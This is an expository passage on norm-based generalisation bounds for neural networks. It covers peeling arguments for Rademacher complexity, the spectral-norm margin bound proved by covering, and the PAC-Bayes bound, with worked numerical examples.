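The theorem concerns networks of sigmoid units, whose activation is bounded and has limited slope. The absolute values of the weights entering each unit add up to at most $A$, but a layer can have any number of units. Bartlett measured capacity with the *fat-shattering dimension*, a version of the VC dimension that takes scores into account. A class shatters a set of points at scale $\gamma$ if each point can be given a reference value such that, for every labelling, some predictor in the class scores every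 positive point at least $\gamma$ above its reference value and every negative point at least $\gamma$ below. The fat-shattering dimension at scale $\gamma$ is the size of the largest set the class shatters at that scale. Two-layer networks with small weights and unlimited width can have infinite VC dimension, but their fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale.

Bartlett bounds this dimension one layer at a time. To limit the capacity of a layer at scale $\gamma$, the proof needs the capacity of the layer below at a finer scale, about $\gamma/A$, and that of the next one down at about $\gamma/A^2$. As a result, $A$ enters to the first power for the top layer, to the second power for the next, and so on. Ignoring most logarithms, and for a fixed margin, the penalty for inputs with $d$ coordinates is of order

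$$(cA)^{L(L+1)/2}\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{n}}$$

for some constant $c$. With $A=3$ and $L=5$, $A^{L(L+1)/2}$ is about 14 million, so the theorem could not certify a real network of that depth. Its contribution was qualitative. It gave a plausible reason why a network with more weights than examples could generalise, and it supported weight decay and early stopping, two habits that keep weights small.

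### Removing one layer at a time

The exponent of $A$ in Bartlett's bound grows with the square of the depth. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, obtained a plain product of one norm per layer for ReLU networks. Their proof uses *peeling*, which bounds the complexity of a network with $L$ layers by that of a network with $L-1$, and repeats until only the inputs are left.

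Take the ReLU networks with a single output whose matrices satisfy $\|W_j\|_F\le M_j$. Let $u(x)$ be the vector that enters a given layer when the network's input is $x$. The output is $W_L\,u(x)$ for the top layer's $u$, which is a linear predictor acting on $u(x)$. The argument for linear predictors therefore gives

$$n\,\widehat{\mathfrak R}_n\le M_L\;\mathbb E_\sigma\sup\Big\|\sum_i\sigma_i\,u(x_i)\Big\|,$$

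where the supremum is over the weights in the lower layers. This step puts the top layer's norm in front.

Now $u(x)=\phi(W_{L-1}v(x))$, where $v(x)$ enters layer $L-1$. Each row $w_k$ of $W_{L-1}$ belongs to one unit. Since $\phi(cz)=c\,\phi(z)$ for $c\ge0$, we can take the length of each row outside the ReLU:

$$\Big\|\sum_i\sigma_i u(x_i)\Big\|^2=\sum_k\|w_k\|^2 s_k^2,\qquad s_k=\sum_i\sigma_i\,\phi\Big(\frac{w_k}{\|w_k\|}\cdot v(x_i)\Big).$$

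The squared row lengths add up to at most $M_{L-1}^2$, so the whole sum is at most $M_{L-1}^2$ times the largest possible $s_k^2$. The sum is largest when all the weight is on a single unit, so the bound does not depend on the width.

The next step removes the ReLU, using the *contraction inequality* from Ledoux and Talagrand's work on random sums:

$$\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_f\sum_i\sigma_i\,\phi(f(x_i))\le\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_f\sum_i\sigma_i\,f(x_i).$$

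To prove it, fix every sign except $\sigma_1$, and write $r(f)$ for the rest of the sum. Averaging over the two values of $\sigma_1$ gives

$$\tfrac12\sup_{f,f'}\big[r(f)+r(f')+\phi(f(x_1))-\phi(f'(x_1))\big].$$

The ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so the difference of the last two terms is at most $|f(x_1)-f'(x_1)|$. Swapping $f$ and $f'$ does not change $r(f)+r(f')$, so we can label the pair so that $f(x_1)\ge f'(x_1)$ and drop the absolute value. This gives the same expression without the ReLU at the first point. Repeating the argument for the other points proves the inequality.

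The peeling step adds a factor of 2 that is not in the inequality. The step involves the largest $|s_k|$, because $s_k$ came from the length of a vector. The largest $|s_k|$ is at most the largest $s_k$ plus the largest $-s_k$. These two have the same average, since reversing all the signs $\sigma_i$ exchanges them, so the bound doubles. With the ReLU gone, each remaining sum is $\sum_i\sigma_i\,w\cdot v(x_i)$ for a unit vector $w$, which is at most $\|\sum_i\sigma_iv(x_i)\|$. This is the expression we started from, one layer lower, with a factor of $2M_{L-1}$ in front.

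A network with $L$ matrices has $L-1$ ReLU layers. Removing them all leaves $\|\sum_i\sigma_ix_i\|$, whose average is at most $B\sqrt n$. Hence

$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}_n\le\frac{2^{L-1}B\,\prod_{j=1}^LM_j}{\sqrt n}.$$

The norms multiply because each step of the proof takes one layer's norm out of the supremum as a factor. Each step also adds a factor of 2, even if every norm is 1.

The bound does not depend on width because limiting the Frobenius norm limits all the rows of a matrix together. Neyshabur and colleagues also considered limiting each unit separately. If each row has length at most $M_j$, a matrix with $h$ rows can have a Frobenius norm as large as $M_j\sqrt h$, and the bound gains a factor of $\sqrt h$ for every hidden layer. For four hidden layers of width 1,024, the extra factor is $32^4$, about a million. If the limit is instead on the sum of the absolute weights entering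 each unit, which is the norm Bartlett used, the bound again does not depend on width.

Weight decay also limits the norm product. Let $S$ be the sum of all squared weights. A geometric mean is at most the arithmetic mean, so

$$\prod_{j=1}^L\|W_j\|_F\le\Big(\frac SL\Big)^{L/2},$$

with equality when all the layers have the same norm. In a ReLU network we can always rescale the layers to make their norms equal without changing the function. Doubling $S$ then allows a product $2^{L/2}$ times as large, which for five layers is 5.7.

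Neyshabur and colleagues showed that a better induction can avoid the factor $2^{L-1}$ for activations with $\phi(-z)=-\phi(z)$, such as tanh, if the sum of absolute weights entering each unit is limited. In that case the negative of every function in the class is also in the class, so taking absolute values does not change the complexity. The ReLU lacks this symmetry, and they gave an example with three data points in which adding one ReLU layer of norm 1 raises the complexity by a twelfth. They concluded that an induction on the Rademacher complexity itself cannot avoid exponential growth with depth, but the example shows only that one step can increase the complexity, by much less than a factor of 2.

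### Moving the factors of 2 into a logarithm

Golowich and colleagues kept the peeling argument but applied it to a different quantity. Write $M=\prod_jM_j$ for the product of the Frobenius limits. For any $\lambda>0$, Jensen's inequality (the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponential) gives

$$n\,\widehat{\mathfrak R}_n\le\frac1\lambda\ln\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_f\exp\Big(\lambda\sum_i\sigma_if(x_i)\Big).$$

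Each peeling step also works inside an increasing convex function such as the exponential. It still produces a factor of 2, but this factor now multiplies the average of the exponential instead of the complexity. Peeling all the layers, with one factor of 2 for each, gives

$$n\,\widehat{\mathfrak R}_n\le\frac1\lambda\ln\big(2^L\,\mathbb E_\sigma e^{\lambda Z}\big)=\frac{L\ln2}{\lambda}+\frac1\lambda\ln\mathbb E_\sigma e^{\lambda Z},\qquad Z=M\Big\|\sum_i\sigma_ix_i\Big\|.$$

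The logarithm has turned a product of $L$ twos into a sum.

It remains to choose $\lambda$. The average of $Z$ is at most $MB\sqrt n$, from the argument for linear predictors. Reversing one sign changes $Z$ by at most $2MB$, so $Z$ is rarely far from its average, and a standard inequality gives

$$\frac1\lambda\ln\mathbb E_\sigma e^{\lambda Z}\le MB\sqrt n+\frac{\lambda M^2B^2n}{2}.$$

A large $\lambda$ makes $L\ln2/\lambda$ small but increases the allowance for random variation in $Z$. The best choice makes the two equal, and the bound becomes

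$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}_n\le\frac{B\,\big(\sqrt{2L\ln2}+1\big)\prod_{j=1}^LM_j}{\sqrt n}.$$

Depth now enters through $\sqrt L$, apart from its effect on the product of norms. The table compares the factors that multiply $B\prod_jM_j/\sqrt n$ in the two bounds.

| Depth $L$ | $2^{L-1}$ | $\sqrt{2L\ln2}+1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 16 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 512 | 4.7 |
| 50 | $5.6\times10^{14}$ | 9.3 |

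The older proof is slightly better for two layers, and the newer one is better from three layers on. Replacing the exponential with a faster-growing function might weaken the dependence on depth further, because the inverse would grow more slowly than the logarithm. However, Golowich and colleagues point out that the proof would then need to control the average of that function at $\|\sum_i\sigma_ix_i\|$, which is difficult.

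The same method works when $M_j$ limits the sum of absolute weights entering each unit of layer $j$. The factor is then $2\sqrt{L+1+\ln d}$ for inputs with $d$ coordinates. With five layers and a limit of 3 on every unit, the norm product is 243, compared with 14 million under Bartlett's exponent, though his theorem was for a different activation.

The *path norm* of a network is the sum, over all paths from an input to the output, of the product of the absolute weights along the path. Neyshabur and colleagues proved that, for a layered ReLU network, the smallest path norm among all weights that compute a given function equals the smallest product of the layers' largest row sums. Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, extended the path norm to other common activations. They proved that, for ReLU networks with a single input number and a fixed limit on the norm, any number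 of extra layers enlarges the class of functions by at most a constant factor. They also proved that deep ReLU networks with a limited path norm cannot oscillate quickly along any direction of the input. Deep networks that do oscillate quickly must therefore rely on the layers multiplying one another's scale, which also makes the norm product large.

### Refinements that use the rank of a layer

The remaining $\sqrt L$ often comes from the proof. Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, reduced it by limiting the spectral norm of each matrix as well as the Frobenius norm. Golowich and colleagues measure the random variation only at the inputs, after peeling every layer. Sellke peels the network in blocks of layers and measures the variation between blocks, where the spectral norms give a tighter limit on the size of the signal. Let $R(k)$ be the product,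 over the lowest $k$ layers, of the spectral limit divided by the Frobenius limit, with $R(0)=1$. The bound is

$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}_n\le\frac{15\,B\prod_jM_j}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{R(0)+R(1)+\cdots+R(L-1)}.$$

The ratio for a layer is 1 only if its matrix can have rank 1, so that its output always lies along a single direction. If every ratio is one half, the sum under the root stays below 2 at any depth and $\sqrt L$ disappears. With the constant 15, however, the whole factor approaches 21, which $\sqrt{2L\ln2}+1$ does not reach until the network has about 295 layers. Sellke's theorem settles how the bound depends on depth for most matrices, but the earlier formula gives a smaller number for a network of ordinary depth.

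Golowich and colleagues had already shown that the dependence on depth can sometimes be removed. They start from networks where every layer after the first has one unit. The later weights are single numbers, so if they are positive they multiply into one factor, and the network computes $\phi(w\cdot x)$ for some vector $w$. Its complexity is of order $MB/\sqrt n$ however many layers it has. A good bound for this class should be of the same order, but the bound with $\sqrt L$ is not.

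For wider networks, the proof uses the ratio of each layer's Frobenius norm to its spectral norm, which is at least 1 for every matrix. Suppose that the product of the Frobenius norms is at most $M$ and the product of the spectral norms is at least $\Gamma$. The second condition rules out networks whose output is close to zero for every input. The ratios of all the layers multiply to at most $M/\Gamma$, so at least one of the first $r$ layers has a ratio of at most $(M/\Gamma)^{1/r}$. When $r$ is large, this bound is close to 1, so that layer's matrix is close to rank 1.

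Replacing this layer's weight matrix with one of rank exactly 1 changes the network's output only a little. The layer then passes on a single number, so the network consists of a shallow network that computes this number, followed by a function of one variable. The spectral norms limit the slope of that function. Functions of one variable with limited slope form a small class, however many layers it takes to compute them, so the layers above this one add only a constant and a power of $\ln n$ to the bound.

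The narrow layer can take a long time to appear. Golowich and colleagues bound the second-largest stretching factor of the chosen matrix, relative to the largest, by $\sqrt{(M/\Gamma)^{2/r}-1}$. With $M/\Gamma=1{,}000$ and $r=50$ this is 0.56, so the matrix may still be far from rank 1. It falls to 0.14 only at about $r=700$. The proof has to balance the error from replacing the matrix, which shrinks as $r$ grows, against the complexity of the first $r$ layers, which grows like $\sqrt r$. For a loss of slope $1/\gamma$ the result is of order

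$$\frac{B\,M}{\gamma}\,\min\left\{\frac{(\ln n)^{3/4}\sqrt{\ln(M/\Gamma)}}{n^{1/4}},\ \sqrt{\frac Ln}\right\},$$

where $\ln(M/\Gamma)$ counts as 1 if it is smaller. If $M$ and $M/\Gamma$ stay below fixed limits, some number of examples is enough for networks of every width and depth. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) accordingly credits the 2015 article with a size-independent guarantee for constant depth, and Golowich and colleagues with one for arbitrary depth.

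The depth-free bound shrinks more slowly as $n$ grows. Halving a bound that shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ takes sixteen times as many examples, compared with four times for $n^{-1/2}$. Ignoring the constants, which the theorem leaves unspecified, the depth-free bound is smaller at $n=60{,}000$ only for networks with more than about 9,000 layers. The theorem is therefore evidence that depth need not matter in principle, but for ordinary networks the formula containing $\sqrt L$ is the better one to compute with.

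### Five layers and 60,000 examples

Suppose a ReLU network has five weight matrices, each with a Frobenius norm of 3, and one output whose sign is the prediction. The inputs have length at most $B=1$, and there are $n=60{,}000$ training examples. The product of the norms is $3^5=243$, and $\sqrt{60{,}000}\approx245$, so $B\prod_jM_j/\sqrt n$ is about 0.99.

Golowich and colleagues quote the older bound with $2^L$ in place of $2^{L-1}$, which doesn't change its order. With $2^L$, the complexity is at most $32\times0.99\approx32$, and with $2^{L-1}$ it is at most about 16. The newer bound gives $3.63\times0.99\approx3.6$.

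To bound the test error, we multiply these numbers by $2/\gamma$, as in the margin bound in Neyshabur (2017), *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*. If every training example has a margin of at least 10, the newer bound contributes $2\times3.6/10=0.72$, while the older form contributes 6.3, which is vacuous. The remaining term in the margin bound adds about 0.022 at 95% confidence, so with that confidence the test error is at most about 0.74. This is not vacuous, but random guessing between two equally common classes gives an error of 0.5.

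These numbers also assume that someone fixed the limit of 3 before training. If we instead choose the class after training, from nested classes with norm products of at most 1, 2, 4 and so on, the network falls in the class with a limit of 256. The complexity term rises to 0.76, the remaining term to 0.036 and the total to about 0.80.

The result is very sensitive to the norm of each layer. In the table, $L$, $B$, $n$ and the margin of 10 stay fixed while the Frobenius norm of every layer changes.

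| Norm of each layer | Norm product | Complexity, older form ($2^L$) | Complexity, newer form | Newer term at margin 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 4.2 | 0.47 | 0.095 |
| 3 | 243 | 32 | 3.6 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 134 | 15 | 3.0 |

The comparison slightly overstates the disadvantage of larger norms, because multiplying all the weights by a constant also raises the margins. But when the norms grow for other reasons, the margins need not grow proportionally.

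Golowich and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a bounded product of norms is quite restrictive in practice. If every layer has a Frobenius norm of at least 2, the product is at least $2^L$, so the bound still grows exponentially with depth even though they removed the exponential factor from the proof. Whether the assumption holds depends on the trained network, and no improvement in the peeling argument can change that. Lower bounds, which come later, show that some dependence on the product is unavoidable in general.

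A Frobenius norm of 2 or 3 is small for a wide layer. A matrix that passes nine directions through unchanged and deletes the rest has a Frobenius norm of exactly 3, although it never lengthens a vector and so has a spectral norm of 1. The gap between the two norms is far larger for a wide identity matrix, as the earlier example showed. *On Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Low Rank Layers* (2024) makes the same point for layers of rank $r$, where the bound of Golowich and colleagues grows like $\sqrt L\,r^{L/2}$. The article uses a chain rule due to Maurer to stop the ranks from multiplying across layers. Such proofs can introduce their own dependence on depth. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) describes a bound for networks of limited norm and rank that still contains a constant raised to the power of the depth, though the bound's authors conjecture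 that a more careful analysis could remove it.

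## The bound from spectral norms and margins

A product of Frobenius norms is large for wide layers even when no layer stretches its input. Bartlett and colleagues proved a bound in which only the spectral norms multiply across layers, and the width-sensitive part of each layer's size enters through a sum.

### The theorem and its factors

The theorem covers networks of the form

$$f(x)=\phi_L\big(W_L\,\phi_{L-1}(\cdots\phi_1(W_1x)\cdots)\big),$$

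where each function $\phi_i$ has Lipschitz constant $\rho_i$ and satisfies $\phi_i(0)=0$. The last function can be the identity, which gives the networks of the earlier sections. For the ReLU, $\rho_i=1$. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest number in each group of coordinates, also has $\rho_i=1$ if the groups don't overlap, and at most $\sqrt m$ if a coordinate can belong to $m$ groups.

Before seeing the data, we choose a *reference matrix* $M_i$ for each layer, of the same shape as $W_i$. Writing $\|\cdot\|_\sigma$ for the spectral norm, the *spectral complexity* of the trained network is

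$$R_W=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^L\rho_i\|W_i\|_\sigma\Big)\left(\sum_{i=1}^L\Big(\frac{\|W_i^\top-M_i^\top\|_{2,1}}{\|W_i\|_\sigma}\Big)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

The norm in the numerator is the sum of the lengths of the rows of $W_i-M_i$. Let $\|X\|$ be the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of all $n$ training inputs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every such network and every margin $\gamma>0$ satisfy

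$$\mathrm{err}(f)\le \widehat r_\gamma(f)+\widetilde O\left(\frac{\|X\|\,R_W}{\gamma n}\ln h+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

where $\widehat r_\gamma(f)$ is the average ramp loss on the training set and $\widetilde O$ hides constants and further logarithms.

The product in $R_W$ is the usual upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. The sum gives a correction factor that grows with each matrix's distance from its reference matrix, relative to its spectral norm. If every layer has the same ratio $c$ of summed row lengths to spectral norm, the correction is $L^{3/2}c$. If one layer's ratio is much larger than the others, the correction is close to that ratio. With zero reference matrices, each ratio is between 1 and $h$, so the correction is between $L^{3/2}$ and $L^{3/2}h$. The bound therefore still depends on depth and width, although they appear explicitly only in the number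 of terms and the logarithm.

We measure the distance of the weights from the reference matrices. In a residual network, where each layer adds a correction to its input, the natural reference is the identity matrix. Bartlett and colleagues used zero for AlexNet. Another common choice is the layer's random initial weight matrix.

If every input has length at most $B$, then $\|X\|\le B\sqrt n$ and the main term is at most $BR_W\ln h/(\gamma\sqrt n)$. The version with $\|X\|$ is slightly better, because a few unusually long inputs raise $\|X\|$ less than they raise $B\sqrt n$. The theorem holds for all margins at once, so we can choose $\gamma$ after looking at the training margins. The number of classes does not appear in the bound. Earlier proofs for several classes treated each score separately, which added a factor of the square root of the number of classes.

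Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network leaves the main term unchanged when the reference matrices are all zero, because $R_W$ and the margins change by the same factor. If any reference matrix is nonzero, rescaling can change the bound, because it moves the weights relative to that fixed matrix.

### Covering the outputs of one layer

The proof replaces the infinite class of networks with a finite list. An *$\varepsilon$-cover* of a set is a list of points such that every member of the set lies within $\varepsilon$ of some point on the list. Here each point is a table of a layer's outputs on all $n$ training inputs, with one row per input. The distance between two tables is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries.

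We can build the list using a lemma due to Bernard Maurey. Suppose a vector $U$ is a combination $\sum_j\alpha_jV_j$ of vectors of length at most 1, with non-negative weights that add up to $\beta$. We draw $k$ of the $V_j$ independently, choosing $V_j$ with probability $\alpha_j/\beta$ each time, then average the draws and multiply by $\beta$. The result equals $U$ on average, and its expected squared distance from $U$ is at most $\beta^2/k$. At least one outcome must have a squared distance no larger than this average, so some combination of $k$ draws lies within $\beta/\sqrt k$ of $U$. If there are $N$ vectors to draw from, there are at most $N^k$ such combinations, and every possible $U$ lies within $\beta/\sqrt k$ of one of them.

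To apply this to a layer, let $Z$ be the table of inputs to the layer, so that its outputs before the activation are $ZW^\top$. Each building block is a column of $Z$, scaled to length 1 and placed, with a plus or minus sign, in one column of an otherwise empty table. There are at most $2h^2$ of these blocks. The output table is a combination of them, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the weights for one output unit add up to at most the length of that unit's row times $\|Z\|$. If the row lengths add up to at most $b$, the total weight is at most $b\|Z\|$. Taking $k=\lceil b^2\|Z\|^2/\varepsilon^2\rceil$ draws gives a cover of size $\mathcal N$ with

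$$\ln\mathcal N\le\left\lceil\frac{b^2\|Z\|^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right\rceil\ln(2h^2).$$

The logarithm of the width in the theorem comes from the number of building blocks, and the (2,1) norm from adding up the weights one output unit at a time. Bartlett and colleagues note that a cover based on the Frobenius norm would introduce a factor of the dimension, even for very simple inputs.

For a reference matrix $M$, we have $ZW^\top=ZM^\top+Z(W-M)^\top$. Since $Z$ determines $ZM^\top$, we can cover the possible values of $Z(W-M)^\top$ and add $ZM^\top$ to every matrix in the list. The limit $b$ then applies to the row lengths of $W-M$.

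Maurey's list is short only when $b$ is small. For matrices of width 1,024 with spectral norm at most 1, row lengths adding up to at most $b=1{,}024$, and an allowed error of $\|Z\|/10$, the formula gives $\ln\mathcal N\approx1.5\times10^9$. A standard volume argument that covers the space of 1,048,576 weights directly gives about $3.2\times10^6$. In this example, the lemma does better only when $b$ is less than about 47.

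### Passing the error through later layers

Suppose we have approximated the signal entering layer $i$ with error $e_{i-1}$, and then pick from the list for layer $i$ with tolerance $\varepsilon_i$. The layer stretches the old error by at most its spectral norm and adds the new one:

$$e_i\le\rho_i\big(\|W_i\|_\sigma\,e_{i-1}+\varepsilon_i\big).$$

For a ReLU network, the error at the output is therefore at most $\sum_i\varepsilon_i\prod_{j>i}\|W_j\|_\sigma$. With three layers of spectral norm 2 and a tolerance of 0.1 at each, the bound is $0.4+0.2+0.1=0.7$.

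We build a separate list for layer $i$ for each entry on the combined list of the layers below. The sizes of the lists multiply, so their logarithms add. An older covering argument, in a 1999 textbook by Martin Anthony and Peter Bartlett, covered the weights instead of the outputs on the training data, and its bound included the number of parameters as a factor. We avoid that factor by following the training inputs from layer to layer, as the proof of the VC bound does.

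Let $s_i$ be a limit on the spectral norm of layer $i$ and $b_i$ a limit on its row lengths, measured from $M_i$. Earlier layers can enlarge the signal, so the table entering layer $i$ has size at most $\|X\|\prod_{j<i}s_j$. Later layers enlarge the error made at layer $i$ by up to $\prod_{j>i}s_j$. Together these give the product of the spectral norms of all the *other* layers, while layer $i$ itself contributes $b_i$. Since

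$$b_i\prod_{j\ne i}s_j=\frac{b_i}{s_i}\prod_{j=1}^Ls_j,$$

the full product comes out in front and leaves a ratio for each layer.

It remains to divide the total error $\varepsilon$ among the layers. If layer $i$ gets a share $\alpha_i$, the sum of the logarithms is proportional to $\sum_i(b_i/s_i)^2/\alpha_i^2$. The best shares are proportional to $(b_i/s_i)^{2/3}$, and they give

$$\ln\mathcal N\le\frac{\|X\|^2\ln(2h^2)}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\prod_{j=1}^Ls_j^2\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^L(b_i/s_i)^{2/3}\Big)^3.$$

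The exponents 2/3 and 3/2 come from choosing the shares that minimise the last factor. For two layers with ratios 1 and 8, these shares are one fifth and four fifths, and the factor is $(1+4)^3=125$. Equal shares would give 260.

The argument works with any operator norm for bounding how errors pass up through the layers, combined with any norm that allows a cover of a single layer. Bartlett and colleagues prove this general version and leave open which norms suit trained networks best.

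### From the cover to a bound on the test error

Changing the scores by $t$ changes the margin by at most $2t$ and the ramp loss by at most $2t/\gamma$. The losses therefore have a cover with $\ln\mathcal N\le Q/\varepsilon^2$, where $Q$ is $4/\gamma^2$ times the coefficient of $1/\varepsilon^2$ above.

To turn this into a bound on Rademacher complexity, we use the fact that if a set contains $N$ vectors of length at most $r$, their largest inner product with a vector of random signs is at most $r\sqrt{2\ln N}$ on average. Applying this once, to a cover at a single well-chosen scale, gives a bound that shrinks only like $n^{-1/4}$, because the cover's members can be as long as $\sqrt n$.

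*Dudley's entropy integral* uses many scales instead. We approximate each predictor coarsely, then correct the approximation with a cover twice as fine, then correct it again. Coarse covers have few members and need long corrections, while fine covers have many members but need only short ones. Adding up the contributions gives, for any $\alpha>0$,

$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}_n\le\frac{4\alpha}{\sqrt n}+\frac{12}{n}\int_\alpha^{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\ln\mathcal N(\varepsilon)}\,d\varepsilon.$$

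With $\ln\mathcal N=Q/\varepsilon^2$, every halving of the scale contributes equally, and the integral is $\sqrt Q\,\ln(\sqrt n/\alpha)$. Since $\sqrt Q$ grows at most like $\sqrt n$, the bound now shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ apart from a logarithm. Bartlett and colleagues take $\alpha=1/n$ and obtain, for limits $s_i$, $b_i$ and a limit on $\|X\|$ that we fix in advance,

$$\mathrm{err}(f)\le\widehat r_\gamma(f)+\frac8n+\frac{72\,\|X\|\ln(2h)\ln n}{\gamma n}\Big(\prod_i\rho_is_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i(b_i/s_i)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

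The constants can be improved. The proof produces $\sqrt{\ln(2h^2)}$, which the 2017 article rounds up to $\ln(2h)$, doubling the term at width 1,024. The article also notes that $\alpha=3\sqrt{Q/n}$ is the best choice. Keeping the square root and using this $\alpha$ makes the main term about seven times smaller when $n=60{,}000$ and the bound is near 1. The article left open whether the theorem can be proved with Rademacher complexity alone, without covers.

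### Norms known only after training

To state the last formula in terms of the trained network's norms, we again use nested classes, which now form a grid with $2L+2$ dimensions: one for the margin, one for the size of the data, and two for each layer.

The grid increases $1/\gamma$ by factors of 2, $\|X\|$ in steps of 1, and each layer's norms in steps of $1/L$. The $k$-th step in any of the norm directions gets a fraction $1/(k(k+1))$ of the failure probability, and these fractions sum to 1. Rounding up to the smallest cell that contains the trained network adds at most $1/L$ to each layer's norms. If every spectral norm is at least 1, this multiplies their product by at most $(1+1/L)^L<e$ at any depth.

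The confidence term again increases only slightly. For a five-layer network of width 1,024 in which each layer has spectral norm 1 and row lengths that sum to 1,024, it rises from 0.015 to about 0.10 when $n=60{,}000$, $B=\gamma=1$ and the confidence level is 95%.

The added $1/L$ matters more in the main term, where it replaces $\|W_i^\top-M_i^\top\|_{2,1}$ with $1/L+\|W_i^\top-M_i^\top\|_{2,1}$. The $\widetilde O$ in the theorem describes a limit in which $n$, $\gamma$, the data and the weight norms all grow, so the $1/L$ disappears. On a finite sample, the $1/L$ keeps this term above zero even when the network's weights equal the references.

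### Adding noise to the weights

A second proof measures how much random noise can be added to the trained weights without changing the network's output much. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, use PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of predictors drawn at random. The *prior* is a probability distribution over predictors fixed before seeing the data, and the *posterior* can be any other distribution, chosen after training. If the posterior is close to the prior, the average error of a predictor drawn from the posterior is close to its average training error.

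The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL. Let the prior be a Gaussian centred at zero with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every weight, and let the posterior be the same Gaussian centred at the trained weights. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^L\|W_i\|_F^2.$$

More noise makes the divergence smaller, but too much noise would ruin the predictions.

To get from the noisy networks back to the trained one, suppose that with probability at least one half the noise changes every score by less than $\gamma/4$, on every input of length at most $B$. Keep only those noise vectors. The difference between two scores then changes by less than $\gamma/2$. If the trained network errs on an example, each of these noisy networks has a margin below $\gamma/2$ there, and if a noisy network has a margin below $\gamma/2$ on a training example, the trained network's margin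 is below $\gamma$. Discarding up to half of the noise at most doubles the divergence, apart from a constant. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the result is

$$\mathrm{err}(f)\le\widehat L_\gamma(f)+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\ln(6n/\delta)}{n-1}},$$

where $\widehat L_\gamma(f)$ is the fraction of training examples with margin at most $\gamma$.

The next step is to bound the effect of the noise. Let $U_i$ be the noise added to $W_i$, with $\|U_i\|_\sigma\le\|W_i\|_\sigma/L$. For a ReLU network, the change in the output is at most

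$$eB\Big(\prod_{i=1}^L\|W_i\|_\sigma\Big)\sum_{i=1}^L\frac{\|U_i\|_\sigma}{\|W_i\|_\sigma}.$$

The product arises much as it does in the covering proof. Noise at layer $i$ acts on a signal that the earlier layers may have enlarged, and the later layers may enlarge the resulting error. The factor $e$ allows for noise in the later layers, which can multiply each layer's norm by up to $1+1/L$.

Rescaling the ReLU layers lets us assume that they all have the same spectral norm, $\beta$. With probability at least one half, every noise matrix has spectral norm at most $\sigma\sqrt{2h\ln(4Lh)}$. Keeping the change in the output below $\gamma/4$ then allows a noise level of

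$$\sigma=\frac{\gamma}{42\,LB\,\beta^{L-1}\sqrt{h\ln(4Lh)}}.$$

Substituting this into the divergence gives the theorem:

$$\mathrm{err}(f)\le\widehat L_\gamma(f)+O\left(\sqrt{\frac{B^2L^2h\ln(Lh)\,\prod_i\|W_i\|_\sigma^2\,\sum_i\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|_\sigma^2}+\ln\frac{Ln}\delta}{\gamma^2n}}\right).$$

The prior cannot depend on the trained weights, but $\sigma$ depends on them through $\beta$. Neyshabur and colleagues again use a grid, which is one-dimensional because the layers are balanced. If $\beta^LB$ is below $\gamma/2$, the scores are too small for any example to have a margin above $\gamma$, so the training term is 1. If it is above $\gamma\sqrt n/2$, the complexity term exceeds 1. Between these limits, about $Ln^{1/(2L)}$ grid values suffice, which is 15 for five layers and 60,000 examples.

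### Which proof gives the smaller number

Both bounds multiply spectral norms and add up a second norm over the layers. Up to logarithms, the PAC-Bayes proof replaces the correction in $R_W$ with

$$L\left(\sum_{i=1}^L\frac{h\,\|W_i-M_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|_\sigma^2}\right)^{1/2}.$$

Bartlett and colleagues remark that this "never improves" on their theorem. The proof uses two inequalities. The sum of the row lengths is at most $\sqrt h$ times the Frobenius norm, by Cauchy–Schwarz, and for any $L$ non-negative numbers, $(\sum_ia_i^{2/3})^{3/2}$ is at most $L(\sum_ia_i^2)^{1/2}$. The two corrections are equal when every row has the same length and every layer has the same ratio.

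The comparison was less clear at first, because the original preprint of the covering theorem used the sum of the absolute entries of $W_i-M_i$ instead of the sum of its row lengths. For a matrix of width 1,024 with every entry equal to $1/1{,}024$, the sum of absolute entries is 1,024, while $\sqrt h\,\|W\|_F$ is 32. The PAC-Bayes bound was therefore better for dense matrices, and the covering bound was better for very sparse ones. After Bartlett and colleagues switched to the (2,1) norm, which is also 32 for this matrix, Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledged that the revised theorem was strictly better than theirs. The PAC-Bayes proof is still shorter, and its noise distribution is easier to adapt.

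### Noise that follows the network's sensitivity

The same amount of noise in every weight is a crude choice, because a trained network can be far more sensitive to some weights than to others. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, let the noise differ between directions in weight space. They introduce a *sensitivity matrix* $A$, chosen so that noise $u$ changes the scores by at most the length of $Au$. They then look for the noise covariance that minimises a bound on the divergence. With $w$ the vector of all the weights and $\kappa\approx4.05$, the solution is

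$$\Big(I+\frac{16\kappa\|w\|^2}{\gamma^2}A^\top A\Big)^{-1}$$

times a common variance, which puts less noise in the directions where the output is more sensitive.

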